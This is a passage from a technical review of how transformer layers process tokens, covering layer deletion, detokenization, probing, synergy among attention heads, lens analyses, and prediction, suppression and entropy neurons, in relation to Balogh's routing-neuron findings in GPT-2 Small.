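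*No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) found that in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models, rare tokens activated a set of influential neurons that common tokens didn't, which is at least compatible with an exception path. The "routing" in its title refers to attention heads, so the title doesn't directly refute such a path. The influential neurons were no more clustered than randomly chosen ones, which is evidence against a tight group like Balogh's Core. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) also studies rare-token neurons, but only in the last layer, chosen because its output feeds directly into the next-token scores. It therefore doesn't show whether earlier layers have the same structure.

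Anyone repeating Balogh's search in a SwiGLU model would first have to define when a neuron fires. A GELU neuron can't output anything below −0.17, so ignoring negative values loses little. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies its gate by a second number that can be strongly negative, so its activation can be far below zero and still have a large effect on the residual stream. The March survey's rule would count that neuron as not firing. Applying the threshold to absolute values or to the gate alone would avoid this, but the two rules would give different firing rates and perhaps different consensus neurons.

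## Feature extraction in the early and middle layers

Researchers can study a model's lower layers by deleting layers, reading the weights directly, or training probes on the residual stream. None of these methods requires searching for switches or choosing a firing threshold. The results mostly suggest that early layers combine neighbouring tokens and middle layers build up meaning, which loosely fits the scaffold and diffuse phases that Balogh describes in GPT-2 Small. They don't show whether Balogh's neurons contribute to either process.

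### Deleting and swapping layers

The June 2025 version of the layer-deletion study by Lad and colleagues covers 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The models have 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. The test data is a million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

To delete a layer, Lad and colleagues set its output to zero, so the residual stream passed through unchanged. To swap two neighbours, they ran layer ℓ + 1 before layer ℓ. They didn't retrain the models. They then checked how often the top guess stayed the same, and how far the output probabilities had moved:

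KL(p, q) = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability that the intact model gives token v, and q(v) is the probability that the altered model gives it. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical.

In the main results, four GPT-2 and four Pythia models kept 72 to 95% of their top-1 prediction accuracy when layers were deleted or swapped. That range presumably leaves out the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models spread their probability over many tokens rather than concentrating it on one. Middle layers were the easiest to do without, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some of their operations can run in either order.

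Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. The GPT-2 result is weak evidence against terminal crystallization, which attributes the structure in layer 11 to its position at the end.

The damage from deleting a layer is a poor guide to whether that layer needs switches. GPT-2 Large can't work without its first layer, yet perplexity rose by only 1.8% when Balogh replaced that layer's MLP with a linear surrogate. The MLP does little that a linear map can't, unlike the first MLP of Pythia-2.8B.

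### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues also compared the layers' outputs and found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar outputs. They based their four stages on these blocks and the deletion results.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join word fragments and nearby tokens into words and names | The first layer is indispensable, and early attention favours nearby tokens |
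| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probes for word meaning improve, while the logit lens still gives no confident next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | From about the midpoint, the logit lens output narrows and approaches the final one, and neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common, and MLP outputs grow longer |

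As evidence for the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell, but the best accuracies were only a little above 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The other half of the evidence is that these layers make little progress towards a prediction. This result may partly be an artifact of the logit lens, which understates what early layers contribute in GPT-2 Small.

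The boundaries between stages are fuzzy enough that one layer may belong to several. Lad and colleagues also note that the stages describe averages, and that individual tokens may follow different processing paths. Routing concerns those individual paths, so the four stages could be right whether or not routing neurons exist.

### Putting a word back together

GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". At "tarian", the residual stream starts with a vector for that fragment alone, which has little meaning by itself. Attention has to bring in information from "Liber" before the vector can represent the whole word, a process called detokenization.

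Lad and colleagues found an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B that appears to combine the tokens of a word. In words that span several tokens, such as "refurbishments", the head attends most strongly from the last token to the first. It showed no such pattern on tokens that don't form a word.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of the same process in GPT-2 Small without running the model. The input to the first attention layer is a token embedding e plus a position embedding p, rescaled by LayerNorm. Multiplying out the formula for the attention score gives six terms, one of which depends on the identities of both tokens:

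affinity(i, j) = e_i W_QK e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)

W_QK combines the two projections that the head uses to compare tokens, and σ_i and σ_j are the standard deviations that LayerNorm divides by. Kamoda and colleagues computed this affinity between a fragment and all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. For "tarian", "Liber" scored highest in head 4. For "iens", the top two tokens in head 7 were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens".

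When affinity was used to predict which token pairs often occur together in web text, head 7 had an average AUC of 0.88, while four of the twelve heads scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Therefore, only some heads join fragments. Two further terms depend only on position and favour nearby tokens, so a head like head 7 attends to tokens that are both close and likely to belong to the same word. On real text, head 7 did concentrate on the nearest tokens.

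The four-stage account by Lad and colleagues describes the first layer as a function of the current token only. These results conflict with that detail, because the first layer's attention in GPT-2 Small already brings in neighbouring fragments.

The weights don't yet explain how the model avoids joining tokens that don't belong together. A word that is a single token needs no detokenization, so something should turn off the attention to its neighbours. Kamoda and colleagues call this a "switch" and leave it to future work. It could be a neuron or part of the attention calculation, for example if the affinity between unrelated tokens is too low.

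### What probes can read at each depth

Work on BERT popularized the idea that layers handle language in a fixed order. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues reported that BERT's layers resemble a traditional language-processing pipeline, with parts of speech readable in lower layers than the relations between a verb and its participants.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. At each layer, they trained one probe to identify a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and another to identify its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes identified the dictionary form with 80 to 100% accuracy in the first layers and did worse with depth. That decline looks like a sequence of stages, but accuracy for inflection stayed near 90 to 100% throughout.

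Li and Subramani also ran the scrambled-label control, which gives every word form a random label. Selectivity, the difference between real and control accuracy, was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but near zero for dictionary forms. The early vectors evidently identify the exact word form so well that a probe can memorize any label for it. The high early accuracy therefore doesn't show that "walk" and "walked" share a representation, and the later decline may reflect a loss of information about the exact word form. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the comparison is also uneven, because there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from.

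A neuron's activation depends on a linear function of the vector entering the MLP, so if a linear probe can read tense or number from the stream at every layer, a single neuron could probably respond to either at any depth. Balogh finds neurons in layer 11 that respond to grammatical categories. If the clearest grammatical switches are in that layer, it isn't because grammatical information first becomes available there.

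Other researchers measure the intrinsic dimension of the vectors, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, including along curved surfaces. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that it rises to a peak partway through the layers. The peak is absent in untrained models and much smaller on random text. Probes for syntax and meaning work poorly on representations from before the peak and fairly well on those from after it. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced the mid-layer peak in all the models it tested and also found a second peak in the late layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

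Whether the middle layers appear to expand or compress information can depend on the measure, so a claim of either means little unless it names the measure used. Li and Subramani counted how many linear directions account for most of the variance, and in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 that number drops sharply in the middle layers. The drop coincides with a few dimensions that have very large values, up to about 8,000 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama 3 model. Those few dimensions dominate the variance, even if the vectors also vary in many subtler ways.

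### Synergy and redundancy

Two components carry redundant information about something if either one alone provides it. They carry synergistic information if it is available only from both together. Partial information decomposition separates the two:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

The left side is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing X₁ and X₂ reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two fair coin flips, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone helps predict Y, but together they determine it, so the whole bit of information is synergy. If X₁ and X₂ are instead both copies of Y, the whole bit is redundancy.

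In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to attention heads. They had models write 100-token responses and recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much synergistic and redundant information persisted from one token to the next. They then ranked the heads on both measures and averaged the difference in ranks within each layer.

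In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the middle layers scored as the most synergistic and the early and late layers as the most redundant. The experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite, an MoE model, showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. The published curves compare ranks and rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, so they show which layers are more synergistic but not by how much.

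Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on competition mathematics more than adding noise to random heads, and noise in redundant heads did the least harm. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, found the same depth pattern in Qwen3-8B, with the synergistic region in layers 11 to 23. In a map of interactions between heads, the synergistic and redundant heads were mixed together on easy science questions but formed two separate clusters on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues call this a "physical phase transition", but they compared only two levels of difficulty, which is too few to tell whether the change is sudden.

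Synergy could in principle explain why Balogh found no routing neurons in layers 4 to 6. Suppose two neurons each fire on half of all tokens. Exactly one fires on each token that needs heavy processing, and either both or neither fire on each of the rest. Together they perfectly identify the tokens that need heavy processing, but each neuron fires on 50% of the tokens in both groups. Balogh's search keeps the eight neurons whose individual firing rates differ most between groups, so it would discard both.

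There is no direct evidence that this happens. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues didn't study MLP neurons, which they list as future work. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) calls the synergistic core "a general property of trained transformers", but cites evidence only from attention heads and routed experts. Synergy in these studies also describes what two components' activity reveals about their own next values, not which tokens need nonlinear processing.

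A simpler explanation is that the signal is spread across many neurons, none of which carries enough to stand out. Balogh could test this against synergy by training linear and nonlinear classifiers on all 3,072 neurons of a middle layer to predict which tokens have long nonlinear residuals. A linear classifier should succeed if the signal is merely spread out, while only a classifier that can combine neurons nonlinearly should succeed if it is synergistic.

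Balogh's survey only partly matches the pattern of redundancy across layers. Consensus neurons in layer 11 become inactive together, so they carry overlapping information, as the studies of attention heads would suggest for a late layer. But early layers are also redundant, and Balogh found only single gateway neurons in layers 1 to 3, with no groups.

### Evidence against a simple ladder

Deleting middle layers does little harm, but damaging their most synergistic heads does a lot. This may be partly because the studies used different tests. Lad and colleagues mostly measured next-token predictions on ordinary text, while Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had models solve mathematics problems.

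Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, show that which layers appear important depends on how the model is scored. They removed layers one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on the same exam questions. Only the first few layers had much effect on scores when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but removing middle or deep layers also caused large drops when the models had to write out an answer.

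The layers that mattered most also varied by task. Llama 3.1 8B depended almost entirely on its first few layers to look up a stored value by its key. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-8B was vulnerable at widely separated depths, including layers 6, 23 and 35 (its last), and accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases.

Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval relies on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. Part of the difference may reflect the length of the answers. If a damaged model gets each token right 99% of the time, and one wrong token spoils the solution, a 200-token solution is correct only 13% of the time. Small damage to any layer could then look like a loss of reasoning ability. But answer length wouldn't explain why some layers matter far more than their neighbours.

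Probes on short phrases give mixed support for the idea that more complex features become readable in later layers. Informal experiments on the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B roughly fit this pattern. Properties of single objects were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies in layers 10 to 15. But in the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, relations and analogies both peaked around layers 12 to 16, became harder to read, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. Qwen 2.5 72B had a similar double peak, while DeepSeek V2.5, a larger MoE model, did not. The analogy results come from only fifty examples, so the exact layers are uncertain.

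Adding layers to a model doesn't necessarily add more stages of processing. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that layers in the second half of a model contribute much less to the residual stream, relative to what is already there, than layers in the first half. They found no evidence that models use extra depth to combine intermediate results on multi-step questions. When they compared models of different depths, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that deeper models spread similar computations over more layers.

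This means we can test for Balogh's phases at specific layers in other models. The diffuse layers, 4 to 6 of 12, correspond to about layers 12 to 20 of the 36 in GPT-2 Large. If the diffuse phase is a general feature of language models, a search for routing neurons in those layers should also find none.

### Where the scaffold and diffuse phases fit

Balogh found gateway neurons in layers 1 to 3 of GPT-2 Small, among the layers where other researchers see models assembling words from tokens (detokenization). These neurons could plausibly help distinguish fragments that need joining from words that are already complete, which the model must do somehow. Kamoda and colleagues cite earlier work that found MLP neurons responding to particular compound words, so early MLPs seem to take part in detokenization.

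Beyond that, the connection is only an analogy. No study appears to have shown that gateway neurons perform detokenization, and some of Balogh's results count against the idea that they do. Layer 0 has no gateway neuron, even though attention already joins fragments there. Layers 7, 8, 9 and 11 each have one, although the model should have finished assembling words long before then. Balogh also identified these neurons by their activity on tokens that need a slight nonlinear correction, which is a different property from being part of a longer word.

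An experiment could compare how often neurons 2882, 2380 and 746, the gateways in layers 1 to 3, fire on the last fragment of a split word and on similar words that are single tokens. If they fire more often on the fragments, zeroing them should make the whole word harder to decode from later layers. Pythia might be a better place to look for such neurons, since linear surrogates replace its early MLPs less well than its other MLPs.

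The diffuse phase has broader but less specific support. In other models, the middle layers have a peak in intrinsic dimension, the clearest information about word meaning and the most synergistic attention heads, all of which is compatible with processing that many neurons share. But Balogh's evidence for the diffuse phase is that a search for individual neurons found nothing, which could also happen if a small group of neurons works only in combination.

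## How late layers settle on the next token

In GPT-2 Small, the layer with the clearest routing neurons adds little to next-token accuracy. Balogh applied the tuned lens to 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and recorded how often the lens's top guess was correct after each layer.

| After layer | Top guess correct | Gain (points) | Tokens whose correct guess first appears here |
|---|---|---|---|
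| Embedding only | 3.5% | – | 3.5% |
| 0 | 9.0% | 5.5 | 6.2% |
| 1 to 4 | 12.6% | 3.6 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 16.2% | 3.6 | 4.0% |
| 6 | 19.0% | 2.8 | 3.4% |
| 7 | 24.6% | 5.6 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 29.7% | 5.1 | 6.0% |
| 9 | 34.9% | 5.2 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 37.3% | 2.4 | 3.7% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 1.7 | 3.0% |

Layers 7 to 9 add 15.9 percentage points, nearly half of the total gain over the embedding. Layers 10 and 11 together add only 4.1 points, so the layers with legible routing aren't where most predictions are made. But the lens measures whole layers, so it can't separate attention's contribution to each gain from that of the MLP, which contains the routing neurons.

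Layer 0 adds as much as any of layers 7 to 9, partly by predicting easy continuations such as "Lincoln" after "Abraham". In Balogh's harder examples, "moon" overtakes "planet" at the layer 10 MLP, and "second" becomes the top prediction only in layer 11.

The logit lens shows an apparent 4.6-point gain in accuracy at layer 11, most of which doesn't require any switching between tokens. The tuned lens already recovers 2.9 of those points from the output of layer 10, using one fixed linear correction for every token.

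The correct guess can still lose first place after what Balogh calls "first lock-in" (the last column). The column adds up to 47%, while final accuracy is 39%, so for about 8% of tokens the correct guess reaches first place at some layer but has lost it by the end.

Top-1 accuracy also doesn't measure changes in probability that leave the top-ranked token the same. Zeroing the last MLP raises perplexity by about 17%, and several kinds of late neuron seem mainly to adjust those probabilities.

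### Neurons that promote or suppress tokens

Multiplying a late neuron's output column by W_U gives an estimate of its direct effect on each token's logit:

e = W_U w_out

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, sorted neurons by the shape of this list, using two standard statistics:

skewness = mean((e − ē)³) / s³

kurtosis = mean((e − ē)⁴) / s⁴

Here ē is the mean of the list and s is its standard deviation. Suppose a neuron raises the logits of 100 out of 50,000 tokens by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. The skewness is then about 22 and the kurtosis about 498, compared with 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. If the neuron lowers those 100 logits instead, the kurtosis stays the same and the skewness becomes about −22.

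High kurtosis identifies a prediction neuron when skewness is positive and a suppression neuron when it is negative. Prediction neurons promote a small set of tokens. One in GPT-2 Medium promotes the years from 1700 to 2050. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Gurnee and colleagues also found partition neurons, which raise the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest.

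In each of five GPT-2 Medium models with different random starting weights, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the layers, and suppression neurons abruptly took over at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

Suppression neurons fire more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but uncertain. Many neurons promote or suppress the same class of tokens, so their separate errors could partly cancel and leave a better-calibrated estimate. If so, a late prediction is a sum of many partial contributions rather than the result of a switch that sends a token down one of two paths.

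Later work suggests that prediction and suppression neurons appear near the output, whatever the depth. *Looped* models run one block of layers several times. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), most looped models have these neurons mainly in the final layers, which run only once. The exception is Ouro, which has them inside the repeated block, so the first layers of each new loop must convert the residual stream back from a form suited to output.

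The categories don't apply as well to newer models with gated activations. Gerstner and Schütze point out that neurons in these models can have strongly negative activations, so the same neuron can add its output column in one context and subtract it in another. For example, it may promote tokens for years in one sentence and suppress them in the next, and the skewness of its weights alone isn't enough to tell which it will do.

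### The neuron for "an"

A single neuron in GPT-2 Large gives an example of a late decision. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the following word, so a model that predicts "an" must already have some information about that word.

Informal experiments used the prompt "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", preceded by a similar sentence about a pear. GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made "a" the top guess. The experimenters then ran the lemon version and replaced one layer's activations at a time with those from the apple version, a method called activation patching. They measured how much of the original gap between the logits of "an" and "a" each replacement restored.

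The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out among those in the model's 36 layers (counting from 0). Restoring the whole MLP in layer 31 recovered 49% of the gap, and restoring neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, so the other neurons in that MLP must have had almost no net effect on this choice.

The neuron's output column points strongly towards the vector for "an", which makes it a good example of a prediction neuron. Information about the apple seems to reach the last word through attention in layer 26, and the neuron helps turn it into a preference for "an" in layer 31. In a test on about 10 million tokens of varied text, "an" was the model's top guess more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always at the highest activations. The model made "an" its top guess only about 1,500 times, although the word occurred 12,000 times.

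The causal evidence for the "an" neuron is better than Balogh's for neuron 2123, because changing the "an" neuron changes the choice. However, the two tests differ a lot, since Balogh averaged over ordinary text, where the effect of the "an" neuron would also be small.

The example also shows that a readable late neuron doesn't have to be in the last layer. In Balogh's measurements, layer 31 has the highest linearization cost of any layer in GPT-2 Large. A single neuron for one word can't explain that cost, but layer 31 is a sensible place to look for others like it.

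### Neurons that change confidence

In the last layer of one GPT-2 Medium model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with unusually large weights and the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron with large weights and no use should have shrunk. When they forced its activation up, the model's probabilities became more spread out, while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron, after the usual measure of spread:

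entropy = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Stolfo and colleagues traced the effect to the final LayerNorm, whose divisor grows when a neuron lengthens the residual stream in directions that W_U almost ignores. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions. They measured how much of a neuron's output column lies in them:

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

The columns of V₀ are the 12 directions that the unembedding matrix W_U shrinks most. The last-layer neurons with the highest ρ also exerted the largest share of their effect through LayerNorm.

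For example, suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an entropy neuron doubles the divisor, the logits become 2, 1 and 0 and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, in the same order. If the first token is correct, the loss rises from 0.14 to 0.41, but if the third is correct, it falls from 4.14 to 2.41. The neuron therefore makes the loss slightly higher on many good predictions and much lower on a few bad ones.

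Neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small appears to reduce the model's confidence in its predictions. In one web text, the writer misspelled "mesotherapy" as "mesotheraphy". After the fragment "Mes", the model confidently predicted the correct spelling, and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model passages of 100 tokens repeated once, which makes the second half very predictable. Capping neuron 2378 at its average from the first half lowered the entropy in the second half by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too sure that the repetition will continue.

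*Token frequency neurons* provide a second way to regulate confidence. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When a model is uncertain, its output tends to resemble overall token frequencies. One neuron in Pythia-410M moves the output closer to those frequencies by making common tokens less likely, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them too often.

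Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B as well as GPT-2. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports related features in Gemma 2 2B that change entropy through the final normalization, but other features in the same directions, which W_U maps to nearly zero, had almost no effect. So a neuron that writes mainly to these directions may regulate entropy, but its output weights alone don't prove it.

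Entropy neurons don't account for all of a model's confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares GPT-2 Medium with an overconfident version retrained to work without LayerNorm. Disabling the three strongest entropy neurons in the original gave both versions the same entropy, but their losses still differed by about 0.06. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), models had largely the same entropy neurons before and after being trained as assistants, so these neurons couldn't explain the change in confidence.

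### Overlap with the vocabulary-reset neurons

Balogh describes a different role for some of the same neurons in layer 11. Five of the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small are among the 20 neurons of the exception handler, where 0.04 would be expected by chance. Of these five, neurons 584 and 2378 are Differentiators, while 1611, 2123 and 2910 belong to the Core, which pushes towards function words. Balogh calls this push a "vocabulary reset".

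The overlap is far too large to be a coincidence, but neurons 740 and 2044 are in the Core and not among the six. Nobody seems to have checked whether these two are token frequency neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues also found in GPT-2 Small. They could be, since promoting common words would look like a reset to function words.

In Balogh's "moon" example, adding the Core's output moves the prediction from "moon" towards "the". If "the" overtakes "moon", the entropy neurons can't be the main cause, because shrinking all the logits keeps them in the same order. Neuron 740 or 2044 would have to raise the logit of "the" relative to that of "moon".

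An experiment could separate the two accounts by zeroing each of the five Core neurons twice, once with the LayerNorm divisor free to change and once with it fixed. An effect that disappears when the divisor is fixed is confidence regulation. An effect that remains and favours common words would support the vocabulary reset.

Neuron 2123 may also behave differently from neuron 2378. In the repeated passages, capping neuron 2123 at its earlier average slightly raised the entropy, so its above-average activations there seem to make the model slightly more confident rather than less.

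### Frequent words first, specific words later

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models "guess, then refine". They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% at the output. By the final layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of those early predictions and nearly all of the early predictions outside the 1,000 most common tokens.

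"Guess" may be too strong a word. If an early residual stream contains little information about the next token, the tuned lens's best imitation of the final output is close to the average output, which ranks common words highest. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the most common token's influence reduced by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the early layers' predictions. This makes a simple bias in the lens an unlikely explanation. But the tuned lens isn't part of the model, so the results don't show that early layers pass predictions of common words to later ones.

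Their three case studies look at different kinds of prediction:

- **Questions with fixed options.** In multiple-choice and sentiment questions, the valid answers, such as A to D, rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers. The order among them changed in the second half.
- **Facts that take several tokens.** For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached first place around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. One-token answers did so around layer 15.
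- **Parts of speech.** When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20.

The first case has the best support, because Gupta and colleagues confirmed it without the lens. While Pythia-6.9B answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced its residual stream at the answer position with one from a sentiment question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it past a transition point. The layers after that point didn't change the type of answer already set in the stream.

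The part-of-speech result is the weakest. If a lens always output "the", the model would appear to settle on "the" in the first layer whenever it ended up predicting that word. Gupta and colleagues also recorded when each token reached the top for the last time and got similar results, but a constant guess would appear settled from the first layer by that measure too. Since the model discards most early guesses of common words, an early "the" is poor evidence that the model has settled on it.

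The fact-recall result is harder to dismiss in this way, because names are rarely default guesses. It suggests that predictions form at different depths for different tokens, even within one answer. This variation doesn't require routing neurons, since every token still passes through every layer.

### How much the second half of the layers contributes

If late layers did the most complex work, later computations should depend heavily on their results. Csordás and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school math problems, and repeated parts of the analysis on other Llama and Qwen models. The size of each layer's addition relative to the stream it enters shrank sharply around the middle of the model and grew again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream grows with depth, so an addition of the same length becomes a smaller share of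 it.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped individual layers. Late layers mattered about as much as early ones for the token the model was currently predicting. But when they skipped a layer in the second half of the model only at earlier positions, the predictions for later tokens hardly changed. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the current prediction.

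The architecture explains part of this difference. A token's vector can influence later positions only through attention in the layers above, and a layer near the top has few layers above it, while the last layer has none. This explains a gradual decline in influence but not a sharp drop at the midpoint.

"Refines" also covers quite different amounts of change. In a December 2025 follow-up, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to locate the transition to refinement in the Qwen 2.5 family with three measures. The first is the point where layers stop weakening what is already in the stream and start strengthening it. The second is the point where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum. The third is the point where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first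 exceeds 0.3. These are the results on grade-school mathematics, as fractions of total depth:

| Model | Layers | Weakening turns to strengthening | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

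By the first measure, the last quarter or so of each model's layers only refine the prediction. By the third, the top candidate tokens don't start to resemble the final ones until the last few layers. The logit lens probably makes this seem to happen later than it does, as it does in GPT-2 Small, and a tuned lens might give earlier figures. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable. In one small model, the KL measure put the transition at 0.75 of total depth on one task and 0.07 on another.

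Refinement can also make the top guess worse. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related. From about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the logit lens showed family words with high probability in every model. In the last layers of almost every model, that probability dipped and the entropy rose, which is consistent with those layers tempering overconfident predictions. On the hardest stories, Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy reached 50% at intermediate layers but fell to 10% at the output. Some of that drop may come from the prompts, which didn't use the format that model was trained on.

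### Whether harder problems use more layers

A model could still reserve its late layers for difficult inputs, which would be a form of routing by depth. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e_l on later tokens:

d = Σ_l l·e_l / Σ_l e_l

The score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps needed to answer a question. Hu and colleagues likewise found no consistent increase from everyday language understanding to competition mathematics, or in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

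Curth and colleagues found some evidence, though limited, that difficulty does matter. In some larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. This study was better suited to detecting an effect because it controlled the number of reasoning steps and looked only at one-word answers. The earlier studies averaged over whole answers, which contain many tokens that are easy whatever the problem.

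With longer chains of relationships, models generally started combining information across words in earlier layers, so the extra layers they used weren't all late ones. This doesn't fit the idea that models leave difficult work to the last layers.

Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, report a much larger effect in models that use tools over several turns. In a coding task, the middle and deep layers of Qwen3-30B-Thinking had little influence on later tokens in the first turn and much more by the fourth. They attribute this to the growing complexity of the task. However, the input also gets longer with every turn, and one of their main measures is the largest effect at any position, which tends to rise with the number of positions even if nothing else changes. They repeated the analysis with other tasks and another model, but neither check controls for length, which would require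 comparing the later turns with simple conversations of the same length.

Training seems to affect how much a model uses its later layers. Curth and colleagues saw clearer differences between easy and hard stories after training models on the task, especially when they let the models lose their general language ability. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models use their depth more effectively when layers are added gradually during training. Stacking transformer layers therefore does not inevitably produce weak late layers, and a routing pattern found in one trained model may also depend on how that model was trained.

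## Groups of neurons with a shared function

A model could organize its neurons by function even if none of them act as switches. A network is modular if each neuron mainly serves one function (functional specialization) and neurons with the same function form a group that the function depends on. If processing becomes more orderly with depth, these groups should be clearest in the late layers.

### Dividing an ordinary MLP into groups

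Dividing an MLP's neurons into groups doesn't change its output, as with Balogh's 27-neuron program. For example, the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Small could form 16 groups of 192, each a small MLP like the experts in an MoE model.

The hard part is choosing groups that mean something. *MoEfication* (2021) describes two methods, both of which produce groups of equal size. One clusters neurons with similar rows of W_in, since these respond to similar inputs. The other measures how strongly each pair of neurons fires together on sample text:

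co-activation(n, m) = Σ_x h_n(x) h_m(x)

The sum covers only inputs x for which the activations h_n and h_m are both above zero. An algorithm then splits the neurons into groups so that the strongest links fall within groups. For gated MLPs, *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) instead clusters the rows of the gate's matrix and divides the other two matrices to match.

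The original aim of grouping neurons was to save computation by running only a few groups for each input. Researchers who want to study the neurons can instead run every group, which leaves the model unchanged.

### Scoring what a neuron does

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) split each function into sub-functions, each a yes/no question about text. Of the 576 sub-functions, 529 involve telling apart two senses of a word, 39 involve recognizing whether a statement of fact is true, and 8 come from standard language tasks such as judging sentiment.

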